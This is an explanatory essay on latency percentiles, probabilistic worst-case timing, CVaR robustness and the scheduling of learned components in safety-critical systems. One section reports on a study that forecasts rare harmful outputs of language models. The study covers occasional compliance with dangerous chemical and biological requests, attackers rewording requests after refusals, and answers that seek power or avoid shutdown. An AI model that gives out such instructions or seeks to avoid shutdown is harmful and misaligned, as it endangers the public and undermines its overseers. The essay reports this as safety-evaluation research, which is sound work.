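Even if only one server reply in 10,000 is slow, a service that must wait for replies from 2,000 servers will be slow for almost one user request in five.

"The Tail at Scale" reports the same effect in a real Google service that spreads each request over a very large number of servers. The 99th-percentile latency was 10 ms for a single server's reply, 70 ms for 95% of all the replies to arrive, and 140 ms for all of them. Waiting for the slowest 5% therefore accounted for half of that 140 ms.

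This is a good reason not to average over server replies. If each reply in the first example takes either 10 ms or one second, the mean reply takes about 20 ms, which looks harmless, but the mean user request takes about 640 ms, which is hard to miss. An average can therefore reveal the problem if the operator measures how long users wait. To keep 99% of user requests fast, the operator has to limit each server to about one slow reply in 10,000, which means monitoring the 99.99th percentile of server response times.

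Dean and Barroso consider it infeasible to remove all variation from large shared systems, so they look for ways to tolerate slow replies rather than bound the slowest one. One is the hedged request, where the client sends a second copy to another server if the first is slow to answer, and uses whichever reply comes first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 ms reduced the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added just 2% more requests. Search services can also return a slightly incomplete answer without waiting for the last few servers.

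Hedging helps only when the server, not the request, causes the delay. A crowded picture that takes long to process will be slow on every server. Hedging also doesn't help with errors, because two copies of a network give the same wrong answer to the same picture. Yet the same multiplication applies to errors. If a task needs 100 correct steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, 63% of tasks contain a mistake.

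### Percentiles in the MLPerf benchmarks

Companies that sell machine learning hardware compare their products using MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. *MLPerf Inference* covers trained models in general use, and *MLPerf Automotive* covers computers for cars. Both specify how requests arrive and which percentile of latency counts.

| Benchmark | Scenario | How requests arrive | Percentile | Reported result |
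|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Single stream | One after another | 90th | Latency |
| Inference | Multistream | Eight samples at a time | 99th | Latency |
| Inference | Server | At random moments | 99th | Highest request rate within a latency limit |
| Inference | Offline | All at once | None | Throughput |
| Automotive | Single stream | One after another | 99.9th | Latency |
| Automotive | Constant stream | At a fixed rate | 99.9th | Latency |

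For language models, the server limits cover the wait for the first token (a word or part of one) and the time for each later token. In version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) set 99th-percentile limits of 3 seconds and 80 ms for the open model GPT-OSS 120B. A stricter interactive scenario allows 2 seconds and 15 ms. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the limits are 2 seconds and 80 ms in the server scenario, and 1.5 seconds and 15 ms in the interactive scenario. In the version 6.1 results, released in September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips led the DeepSeek-R1 test in both the server and offline scenarios.

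The server scenario combines the two measures, which suits a soft real-time service. Hardware makers compete on throughput, which depends on the mean, but a result counts only if 99% of requests stay within the limit. Throughput alone is enough for offline work because nobody is waiting. MLCommons has since started another benchmark for hosted models. Its page, *MLPerf Endpoints*, says that "measuring averages ignores reality", because some queries take very long and latency rises sharply when a system nears full load. That criticism is fair for a chatbot but too strong for a job that runs overnight.

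The automotive rules are stricter, but they still specify a percentile. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that emergencies impose hard limits of milliseconds. They chose the 99.9th percentile as a compromise, because each further decimal place needs more samples and they wanted companies to finish a round of tests in about a day instead of weeks. The constant-stream test sends 12 or 15 frames a second, depending on the model. At 15 frames a second, the slowest 0.1% is one frame every 67 seconds on average, so the result is useful for comparing chips but not as a worst-case time in a schedule.

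MLPerf's rules are more lenient on errors than on time. A submission must usually keep 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's average accuracy. Shojaei and colleagues themselves warn, however, that a speed-up that reduces accuracy may work in some driving scenes and fail in others.

### A search for bad days in a public cloud

Percentiles and means from past data are also limited to the mixtures of requests that happened to occur. *A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequences for the part of Linux that spreads work over a computer's processors. Developers test each change on benchmarks, and a change that helps some workloads tends to hurt others. Goel and colleagues used a program that searches for inputs with bad results, and found a case where one processor stays overloaded and its tasks get less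 than 60% of the running time of any other task. They concede that such searches can be too pessimistic without realistic assumptions and can't produce a 99th percentile, because the searches use no distribution.

In *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues (2025) apply a similar search to a heavily used learned system that assigns virtual machines, which are rented shares of a server, to physical servers. One model predicts whether a virtual machine will use much of its processor capacity, and another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. A packing rule uses both predictions to fill the servers tightly. If the predictions are too low, a server becomes overloaded and the operator has to move running virtual machines elsewhere.

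Operators usually test such a system by replaying past requests and estimating the expected number of overloaded servers. The new tool, SANJESH, searches for the sequence of requests and predictions that makes the allocator perform worst compared with one that has perfect foresight. It considers only sequences whose statistics, such as each model's accuracy and how often both models err on the same machine, stay within ranges that cover 99.99% of plausible outcomes. These statistics come from three weekdays of real requests in July 2024.

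SANJESH found scenarios with up to four times as many overloaded servers as replay did. Of the high-risk combinations of features it flagged, 46% occurred in the real records. Shuffling the requests still left about 3.5 times the replay figure, so their exact order mattered little. In another test, the researchers kept only the flagged machines that appeared in the records, filled the gaps with random real ones and shuffled the order. The risk was still about double. When they searched for wasted capacity instead, the allocator used up to 16 more servers on average than one with perfect foresight, compared with two in replay.

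The operator's average could still be correct despite these results. Replay estimates what happens on a typical day, while SANJESH searches for a bad day without estimating how often such days occur. A scenario can be near the limits of several permitted ranges at once, which may make it much rarer than a value near the limit of any one range. The overload figure that the search maximises is itself an average over a day's ten-minute intervals. It may also understate the worst case, because the tool solves the problem in small pieces under a time limit and can miss worse scenarios.

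Bostandoost and colleagues also tested drift by changing how features relate to outcomes in 40% of the data. The worst risk they could find rose by only 3% when they changed the processor model's data and 7% when they changed the lifetime model's. They conclude that the operator could retrain the processor model weekly instead of daily. These results are reassuring about the worst case, but they don't show that average risk would be as stable.

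The SANJESH paper advises operators to reserve spare servers for the worst case found, not for the simulated average. Where an overload costs money but endangers nobody, keeping 16 spare servers instead of two makes sense only if overloads are frequent enough to cost more than the idle servers, and SANJESH doesn't estimate that frequency.

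## The case for a bound on the probability of failure

An operator choosing between two and 16 spare servers needs to know how often the bad days come. An engineer who finds that a braking command could be late under some extreme combination of conditions has the same question, and neither the mean nor the maximum answers it. Some engineers therefore want a verification to show that failure is improbable enough:

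$$\Pr[\,R > d \ \text{ or } \ E > e\,] \le p$$

Here $R$ and $E$ are again the response time and the error, with limits $d$ and $e$. The limit $p$ is the acceptable exceedance probability, and it should be lower when a failure can do more harm.

With a bound on the probability of failure, fast frames can't offset late ones the way they can in a mean, and a single slow frame doesn't refute the bound as it would a claimed maximum. The drawback is that the bound requires knowing how often inputs and hardware states occur, including those so rare that they may never appear in a test.

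### Targets per flight hour

The strongest argument for bounding the probability of failure is that safety rules already set such bounds. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts failures of large aircraft by their effect and gives each class an acceptable average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
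|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ or less |

This probability is the number of times engineers expect the failure to happen over the working life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A thousand aircraft flying 60,000 hours each would fly 60 million hours in total, so a catastrophic failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of happening at least once in the fleet.

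The figure of one in a billion goes back to British rules from the time of Concorde. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit.

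An average over a whole flight could hide a danger that lasts only a few minutes, so the FAA wants a failure that is dangerous only in one phase of flight to meet the target in that phase. Suppose an automatic landing system has a one-in-100-million chance of a catastrophic failure on each landing, and flights last ten hours. Averaged over the flight, that is one in a billion per hour, which would meet the target. The FAA's method instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight, so the system misses the target by a factor of ten. Even when a system meets the target, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, with narrow exceptions.

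Railway engineers use a similar figure, the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest hourly rate at which a given hazard may occur. The European standard EN 50129 requires a function to meet the strictest of four safety integrity levels if its hazard rate must stay below one per 100 million hours.

These figures apply to software much less than they seem to. The FAA intends its numbers only for "statistically controllable" contributors, such as the random failure of a valve or a circuit. A program doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, it fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, and tables of component failure rates don't show how often that happens. The FAA therefore handles software mistakes through development assurance, which means planned checks of requirements, design and code, such as those in DO-178C. Railway standards do much the same. An engineer who favors worst-case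 evaluation can fairly object that one in a billion is a target for the aircraft's function, not a measured property of its code.

Learned components have reopened the question because their developers already measure error rates. In its machine learning guidance, EASA asks applicants who need a numerical safety assessment for performance figures that give a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. One method it suggests is to take the error rate on the development data, add a margin for how much worse the network may do on new data, and then work out how later processing changes the result. EASA warns that these error rates are averages and acknowledges that relating them to safety analysis is difficult. Its 2026 description of its approach still lists a clear link to the safety assessment among the elements of AI assurance.

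At level C, EASA's initial ceiling for learned components, failures are at most major, so the target would be a failure probability of about $10^{-5}$ per hour. A detector that errs on 2% of frames, with a margin of half a percentage point, could make up to 2,700 errors an hour at 30 frames a second. Suppose a later stage acts on an error only if it persists for seven frames. If errors were independent, the probability of seven in a row would be $0.025^7$, which gives about one wrong action in 1.5 million hours, well within the target. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. The assumption of independence therefore needs to be checked, just as EASA asks designers who duplicate a component for reliability to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated.

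### From hours to single inferences

A target per hour has to become a target per run before anyone can apply it to execution times. At 30 inferences a second, an inference being one run of the network, there are 108,000 an hour. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of missing its deadline, the expected number of overruns is

$$108{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.0001 \text{ per hour}$$

or about one in 9,000 hours. That is roughly a year of non-stop driving, yet a million cars driving an hour a day would have about 108 overruns a day between them.

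The expected number of overruns is correct even if they come in clusters. But calculating the chance of getting through $n$ inferences without an overrun as $(1-p)^n$ assumes that inferences are independent, so that one slow inference doesn't make another more likely. This assumption matters most where only repeated overruns are dangerous. If a car can tolerate one late frame but not two in a row, independence gives a probability of $10^{-18}$ per pair, or one dangerous event in about nine trillion hours. If half of all slow frames are followed by another slow one, perhaps because the car is at a crowded junction, there is one dangerous event in about 18,500 hours.

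If a single overrun could be catastrophic, the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour allows each inference an overrun probability of only about $10^{-14}$. The survey *Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis* (Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit of $10^{-15}$ per execution as an example.

### How engineers construct a pWCET

Nobody can observe such probabilities directly, because a hundred trillion inferences at 30 a second would take more than 100,000 years. A shorter test without overruns supports only a much weaker claim, so engineers extrapolate. A probabilistic WCET, or pWCET, is a curve that gives an upper bound on the probability of exceeding each time limit. Most methods for estimating one from measurements use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists and insurers use to estimate floods and losses larger than any on record.

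In the usual procedure, as Cazorla and colleagues describe it, the engineer runs the program many times on the real hardware and tests whether the times look like independent draws from a single distribution. Ordinary times reveal little about extreme ones, so the engineer then keeps only the longest. One method splits the runs into blocks of, say, 100 and keeps the longest time in each. If the blocks are large enough, these block maxima approximately follow a generalised extreme-value distribution:

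$$G(x) = \exp\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

$G(x)$ is the probability that the longest time in a block is at most $x$. The location $\mu$ shifts the curve, the scale $\sigma$ stretches it, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail decays. If $\xi$ is negative, running times have a finite maximum. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential, and if $\xi$ is positive, the tail decays so slowly that very long times remain plausible. For blocks of $b$ independent runs, a single run exceeds $x$ with probability $1 - G(x)^{1/b}$.

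The other method keeps every run that exceeds a high threshold $u$. The excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which gives

$$\Pr[T > t] = \zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $T$ is the running time and $\zeta$ is the share of runs above $u$. The engineer fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the excesses, chooses an exceedance probability $p$, and solves for the time:

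$$t_p = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

For an exponential tail this becomes $t_p = u + \sigma \ln(\zeta/p)$.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs take longer than 15 ms, so $\zeta = 0.01$, and the fitted scale is 0.8 ms. The result then depends on the shape parameter.

| Shape $\xi$ | Exceeded once in 1,000 runs | Exceeded once in a billion runs | Largest possible time |
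|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 16.6 ms | 21.4 ms | 23 ms |
| 0 | 16.8 ms | 27.9 ms | none |
| 0.1 | 17.1 ms | 47.1 ms | none |

The three curves agree to within half a millisecond on the times the engineer has observed. At a probability of one in a billion, the first two meet a deadline of 33 ms and the third misses it by 14 ms. An estimate of $\xi$ from 100 excesses has a standard error of about 0.1, so the engineer can't reliably distinguish the three curves from these measurements. At the stricter limit of $10^{-14}$ per inference, even the exponential tail reaches about 37 ms, which is past the deadline.

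*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) is a more modest application to machine learning. It describes PRISM, a system that estimates people's posture from radar. Its developers had set their time limits at 5% above the 99.9th percentile. They then fitted a Pareto tail to 10,000 frames for each configuration and estimated the time that one frame in a million would exceed. This was 0.4 to 1.3 ms above their limits, and every fitted shape parameter was between −0.12 and −0.08. They take these results as support for the 5% margin, although the margin falls slightly short of a one-in-a-million bound. Even that bound would allow an overrun about every nine hours at 30 frames a second. They describe their guarantee as a high-confidence bound from measurements, not a proof.

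### Objections to the fitted curve, and the reply

A fitted curve reflects only the conditions the engineer measured. If one run in a million took 200 ms, as in an earlier example, the 10,000 measured runs would probably not include one, and the exponential curve would put the probability of such a run below $10^{-100}$. Cazorla and colleagues call this the problem of representativeness. Conditions during measurement must be no more favourable than those in operation. In 2019 they found research on it for systems with deliberately randomised timing, but none for ordinary commercial hardware.

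Ignoring dependence between runs can be just as misleading. *What Really is pWCET?* (Bozhko, Marković et al., 2023) describes a program that cycles through four paths in a fixed order, taking 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time, each plus or minus 2. It starts every 50 units and has priority over a second program, which needs 110 units of processor time within 200. Any four consecutive runs of the first program include each path once, so together they take at least 92 units. The two programs therefore need at least 202 units in total, and the second always misses its deadline. The pWCET curve for a single run correctly gives each path a probability of one in four. But an engineer who treats the four runs as independent draws from that curve will calculate a chance of about 25% that the second program finishes on time, because some combinations of draws contain several short runs.

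Extreme-value theory in its basic form also assumes that runs are independent and come from one distribution, and *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) notes that execution times often violate its assumptions. Some researchers add random padding to the measurements to weaken the dependence between them, but Cazorla and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that this always produces a reliable bound.

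Researchers also disagree about the shape of the tail. Some always use an exponential tail, arguing that real-time programs finish in bounded time. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that choosing one family of distributions in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

*Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) belongs to a line of work that uses probability inequalities instead of fitting a tail. For the original detector, with its 10 ms and 60 ms frames, a version of Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the probability of exceeding 33 ms, compared with a true probability of 1%. This version uses only the mean and standard deviation, and it holds for any distribution that has them. However, the engineer still has to estimate both from a sample, and 4.7% is far above one in a billion.

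Defenders of pWCET reply that the alternatives are less certain than they look. Cazorla and colleagues argue that a bound from static analysis depends on the quality of the processor model, which can be incomplete because manufacturers keep details secret, and that there is generally no way to quantify the resulting uncertainty. In their view, no sensible designer of a critical system assumes that overruns never happen. Designers add monitors and redundant components so that an overrun doesn't make the system unsafe, and they already use probabilities for hardware faults such as those caused by particles from space. Cucu-Grosjean's *Statistical, Stochastic or Probabilistic (Worst-Case Execution) Execution Time?* also defends the approach as a way to reduce the pessimism of analyses that consider only worst-case scenarios.

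To make measurements more representative, defenders propose randomising the timing. A cache, the small fast memory next to a processor, normally stores data according to fixed rules, so an unlucky layout could slow every run in service without ever appearing in a test. If the cache places data at random, each run samples a new layout, and bad layouts appear in tests as often as they will in use. To address dependence between run times, Bozhko and colleagues keep pWCET but define it more strictly. They proved, with the proof-checking program Coq, that engineers may treat run times as independent when a pWCET curve meets this definition, though someone still has to show that a particular curve meets it.

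The comparison with particle strikes is only partly convincing, because particles arrive regardless of the traffic, whereas slow frames may occur mostly in crowded streets. A pWCET looks most credible where the extrapolation is short, the hardware randomises its timing and a fallback can take over after an overrun.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

A bound on the probability of failure does not measure how bad a failure is. Suppose two detectors place pedestrians to within 10 cm on 99% of frames. On the remaining 1%, one is off by 1 metre and the other by 30 metres. If the largest acceptable error is 50 cm, both have a 1% probability of failure.

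Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, separates them. It is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes, and investors use it to measure the risk of a portfolio. For the worst 1% of frames, it is 1 metre for one detector and 30 metres for the other. For the worst 5%, which also includes some ordinary frames, it is 0.28 and 6.08 metres. For the worst share $\rho$ of a loss $L$, the formula is

$$\text{CVaR} = \min_{a}\left\{a + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-a,\,0)]}{\rho}\right\}$$

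The best choice of $a$ is the percentile where the worst share begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which losses in that share exceed that percentile. CVaR is never below this percentile, so if the CVaR of the worst 1% of errors is at most 50 cm, the probability of an error above 50 cm is at most 1%. But CVaR is still a mean, and one enormous error among many moderate ones may barely change it.

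### Robustness to most disturbances

Robey and colleagues used CVaR to train image classifiers that tolerate most small disturbances of an image. The established method, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging disturbance of each training image and trains the network to withstand it. This usually lowers accuracy on undisturbed images, and they argued that a few rare disturbances cause most of the drop. Their criterion, probabilistic robustness, requires the network to classify an image correctly under all but a share $\rho$ of random disturbances.

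They proved for a simplified problem, with two classes that each follow a bell curve, that the loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. This holds for any $\rho$ above zero but not at zero, where the network must withstand every disturbance. The loss shrinks because a random disturbance spreads over all $d$ directions, and little of it points towards the boundary between the classes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a random disturbance typically pushes it about 1/55 as far towards the boundary as the most damaging disturbance within the same size limit.

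The percentile is difficult to optimise directly, so they minimised CVaR, the tightest convex upper bound on it. For each training image, the program draws random disturbances, finds the loss that separates the worst share of them from the rest, and adjusts the network to reduce the losses above that threshold. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, changing each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

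| Training | Correct on undisturbed images | Correct under at least 99% of random disturbances | Correct under a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Best adversarial method tested | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

In 2022 this was a clear improvement in accuracy under random disturbances, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It beat the best rival by 5.65 percentage points, slightly less than the "more than six" that Robey and colleagues state. The gain was smaller on two easier datasets: 1.8 points on house numbers and 0.2 on handwritten digits.

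The last column shows that someone who searches for a damaging disturbance can fool the network on more than 99% of images, so the method offers no protection against an attacker. Proofs that cover every disturbance in a region address a much stricter requirement. The 99% in the method's own test also refers only to random changes to individual pixels. Rain, glare and dirt on a lens follow different patterns, so a network could pass this test without being reliable in any of those conditions.

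*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the choice of distribution by proposing a conservative estimate of risk for use when the distribution of disturbances is unknown. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) continues the work on training methods.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

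A language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. A test with a few thousand queries can easily miss behaviour that will appear among billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory to predict such behaviour before anyone has seen it.

Instead of recording only whether each answer is harmful, they measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. For the highest scores, extreme-value theory suggests a straight line:

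$$\ln \Pr[\text{score} > \psi] \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest test queries and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The line then predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

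The main experiment used 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It measured how likely each query was to make each of four models, two versions of Claude and their base models, produce a specific harmful sentence. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of those outside that range must have been very far off. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

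A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

As with slow server replies, small probabilities of failure can add up over many queries, even when no single query is very risky. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. When they forecast from 1,000 test queries, their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

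Most of these results concern one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the key word more than half the time. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose answers that gained power or avoided shutdown. Their predictions of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and might behave differently in open-ended work.

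Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolations against larger sets of queries, but nobody can do this for a pWCET at one in a billion. Their forecasts never reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, whereas going from 10,000 measured run times to one in a billion takes five orders of magnitude and going to $10^{-14}$ takes ten. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions will reword the request after each refusal, so real queries could be riskier than forecast even if the straight line fits perfectly.

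## The case for guaranteeing the worst case and optimising the typical one

If the rest of a system can always compensate for a learned component's failure, nobody needs to predict exactly how rare that failure is. Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020), in *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, build on this by treating safety as a constraint that must hold in every case and performance as an objective that need only be good in typical cases.

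They use "typical" to cover all behaviour except pathological cases that are extremely unlikely in practice, so a typical figure is not a mean. They suggest an engineer could obtain the guaranteed figure by static analysis under pessimistic assumptions, and the typical one by running the component under a wide range of ordinary conditions and taking the worst result.

### A two-stage example

Their model is a computation with several stages in a fixed order. For each stage, the engineer chooses among several programs, some of them learned. Each program has a known longest running time and a value that measures the quality of its result. The computation is safe if the values of the chosen programs add up to at least a required total. The aim is to guarantee this minimum quality while finishing as quickly as possible.

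In their example the required total is 10.

| Stage | Program | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | E | 3 | 6 | 10 |

After the first stage, a monitor determines the value obtained, and the system picks the fastest second program that is guaranteed to supply the rest. If the system starts with A, it gets at least 6 and needs at most 4 more, which D guarantees, so the total time is at most 50. A typically delivers 7, so E is enough and the total is 40. If the system starts with B, it may get only 4 and need 6 more, which only C guarantees, for a total of 60. But B typically delivers 6, so D is enough and the total is 30.

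Both starts are safe. An engineer would choose A to optimise the worst case and B to optimise the typical case. A deadline of 55 would rule out B, while a deadline of 60 would allow either. Suppose A and B were equally likely to fall short of their typical values, and every run took the time just calculated. B would then be faster on average unless more than half of all runs were atypical.

The system may use program $j$ in stage $i$ only if

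$$v_{ij} + \Delta_{i+1} \ge V'$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the program's guaranteed value, $V'$ is the value still needed, and $\Delta_{i+1}$ is the most that the remaining stages can guarantee. B passes because 4 + 7 = 11. Typical values play no part in this check. They only help to choose among the programs that pass it:

$$T[i,v] = \min_{j \text{ safe}} \left\{ c_{ij} + T[i+1,\; v - v^{T}_{ij}] \right\}$$

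Here $c_{ij}$ is the program's longest time, $v^T_{ij}$ is its typical value, and $T[i,v]$ is the shortest total time the engineer can promise for typical runs when stages $i$ onwards must supply a value of $v$. In the example, $T$ for the whole computation is the smaller of 30 + 10 and 10 + 20, which is 30. E would typically supply the 4 still needed after B, but its guaranteed value is only 3, so the system has to use D. The engineer fills in the table of $T$ in advance, so the running system only has to look up its next choice.

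### The cost of optimising for the worst case

Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on randomly generated computations. Each stage had a conventional program and a learned one, which guaranteed less but typically delivered more. When every program delivered exactly its typical value, schedules optimised for the worst case took 17% to 78% longer on average than schedules optimised for the typical case, and usually 35% to 60% longer.

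The typical-case schedules were bound to win this comparison because it included only typical runs. The figures show how much time worst-case optimisation loses on ordinary runs, but not how much typical-case optimisation loses on unusual ones. The researchers call their own evaluation "somewhat cursory".

The results also depend on how the random computations are generated. Always choosing the fastest safe program took about five to six and a half times as long as the best typical-case schedule, but the same rule came close to the best schedule in earlier simulations by Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*. That paper, which introduced the model, is also more cautious about choosing between the two objectives and argues that the choice depends on the application.

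### Leaving time for the fallback

Many designs use a simpler version of the idea. The system runs a learned component, checks its result, and switches to a verified fallback if the result is late or untrustworthy. The fallback must still have time to finish, so at the moment of the switch

$$t + C_f \le D$$

where $t$ is the time already spent, $C_f$ is the fallback's WCET, including the time to switch, and $D$ is the deadline.

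The original detector takes 10 ms on some frames and 60 ms on others, and its deadline is 33 ms. If the fallback is a simple obstacle detector with a WCET of 8 ms, the system can wait up to 25 ms for the network. On most frames the network finishes long before that. On the others, the system abandons the network at 25 ms, and the fallback delivers its result by 33 ms. Every frame meets the deadline, even without a known bound on the network's running time. But if the fallback needed 25 ms, the system would have to switch after 8 ms, too early for the network to finish even the 10 ms frames.

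This works only if the system can stop the network partway through or run the fallback on a separate processor. Otherwise it must also reserve the network's WCET, $C_n$, and may start the network only if $t + C_n + C_f \le D$.

### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

*IDK Cascades* (2017) proposed adding a small classifier to an image-recognition network so that it can answer "I don't know" (IDK) when it is too uncertain. When it does, the system runs the next network in a sequence, called a cascade. The original aim was to save time on easy inputs. In *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022) showed how to minimise the mean running time while guaranteeing that a deadline is met. They assume that the last classifier in the cascade always gives a real answer.

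In their example, the last classifier takes 10 time units, and a faster one takes 5 but answers only 60% of inputs. Running the fast one first lowers the mean to 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units but raises the worst case to 15, much like the early exit described above. With a deadline of 12, the system would have to run the last classifier alone.

Baruah (2021), in *Real-Time Scheduling of Multistage IDK-Cascades*, considers several such stages that share one deadline. With two stages like the one above and a deadline of 25, the engineer could use the cascade in only one of them, because 15 + 10 = 25 but 15 + 15 = 30.

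The mean also depends on whether the classifiers tend to leave the same inputs unclassified. Suppose one network classifies 60% of inputs, and another classifies 80%, including all of those. The second then classifies only half of the inputs that the first leaves unclassified. A mistake in these percentages makes the cascade slower on average but can't make it miss its deadline, because the deadline check uses only worst-case times. In *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) construct cascades that limit how much the mean time rises if the percentages are wrong.

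A confident wrong answer is more serious because it ends the cascade. Baruah and Burns, in *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Real-Time Classification with IDK Classifiers*, treat such answers as faults. To tolerate one fault, their system accepts an answer only if two classifiers that can check each other agree on it, and otherwise runs the fallback. Two classifiers that share a sensor may not qualify, since the same bad input could mislead both. The guarantee still assumes that no more classifiers fail than the engineer planned for, and that the fallback either has no faults or handles its own.

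### Latest start times for hazard detectors

*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) applies typical running times to a system that must decide whether the area ahead is clear. The system reports a hazard if any of its classifiers does, so each extra classifier can reduce missed hazards but may add false alarms. The goal is to minimise false alarms within a time limit and a limit on missed hazards.

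The test data came from microphones and ground-vibration sensors used to detect particular vehicles. In one example, the system had to respond within 50 ms and miss at most 8.5% of the target vehicles. One set of three classifiers gave false alarms in 3.1% of cases with no target vehicle, but it could take 54.3 ms, so a fixed plan had to use another set with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

The better set typically needs only about 40 ms, so a flexible plan can start it and switch to faster classifiers if it runs late. The second classifier may start only if the first finishes within 20.8 ms. It then takes at most 23.9 ms, which leaves just enough time for the third. If the first classifier takes longer than 20.8 ms, the system runs two faster ones instead. The first takes at most 25.1 ms and the two faster ones take at most 21.5 ms together, so the answer is ready within 46.6 ms.

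Across 1,000 random combinations of limits and running times, the average false-alarm rate was 6.2% for the fixed plan and 5.2% for the flexible one. A hypothetical planner that knew every running time in advance achieved 4.8%. The fixed plan did better than the flexible one in 3% to 9% of the runs, depending on which percentile defined a typical time.

The guarantees in this case study are weaker than they sound. The "worst-case" times are 99th percentiles of measurements on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. If overruns are independent, at least one of three classifiers will exceed its "worst-case" time in about 3% of runs, although time saved elsewhere may compensate. Abdelzaher and colleagues suggest using proper timing analysis when more reliability is needed, or reporting a hazard whenever a classifier overruns. The limit on missed hazards is also only an average over test data.

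### Simplex: a monitor, a switch and a safe controller

Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers safely. It combines a high-performance controller with a simpler, safer one and a monitor that switches between them. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) use this architecture to contain neural networks. The network runs under Linux in one partition of a chip, while the monitor and safe controller run in another partition with its own processor cores and memory.

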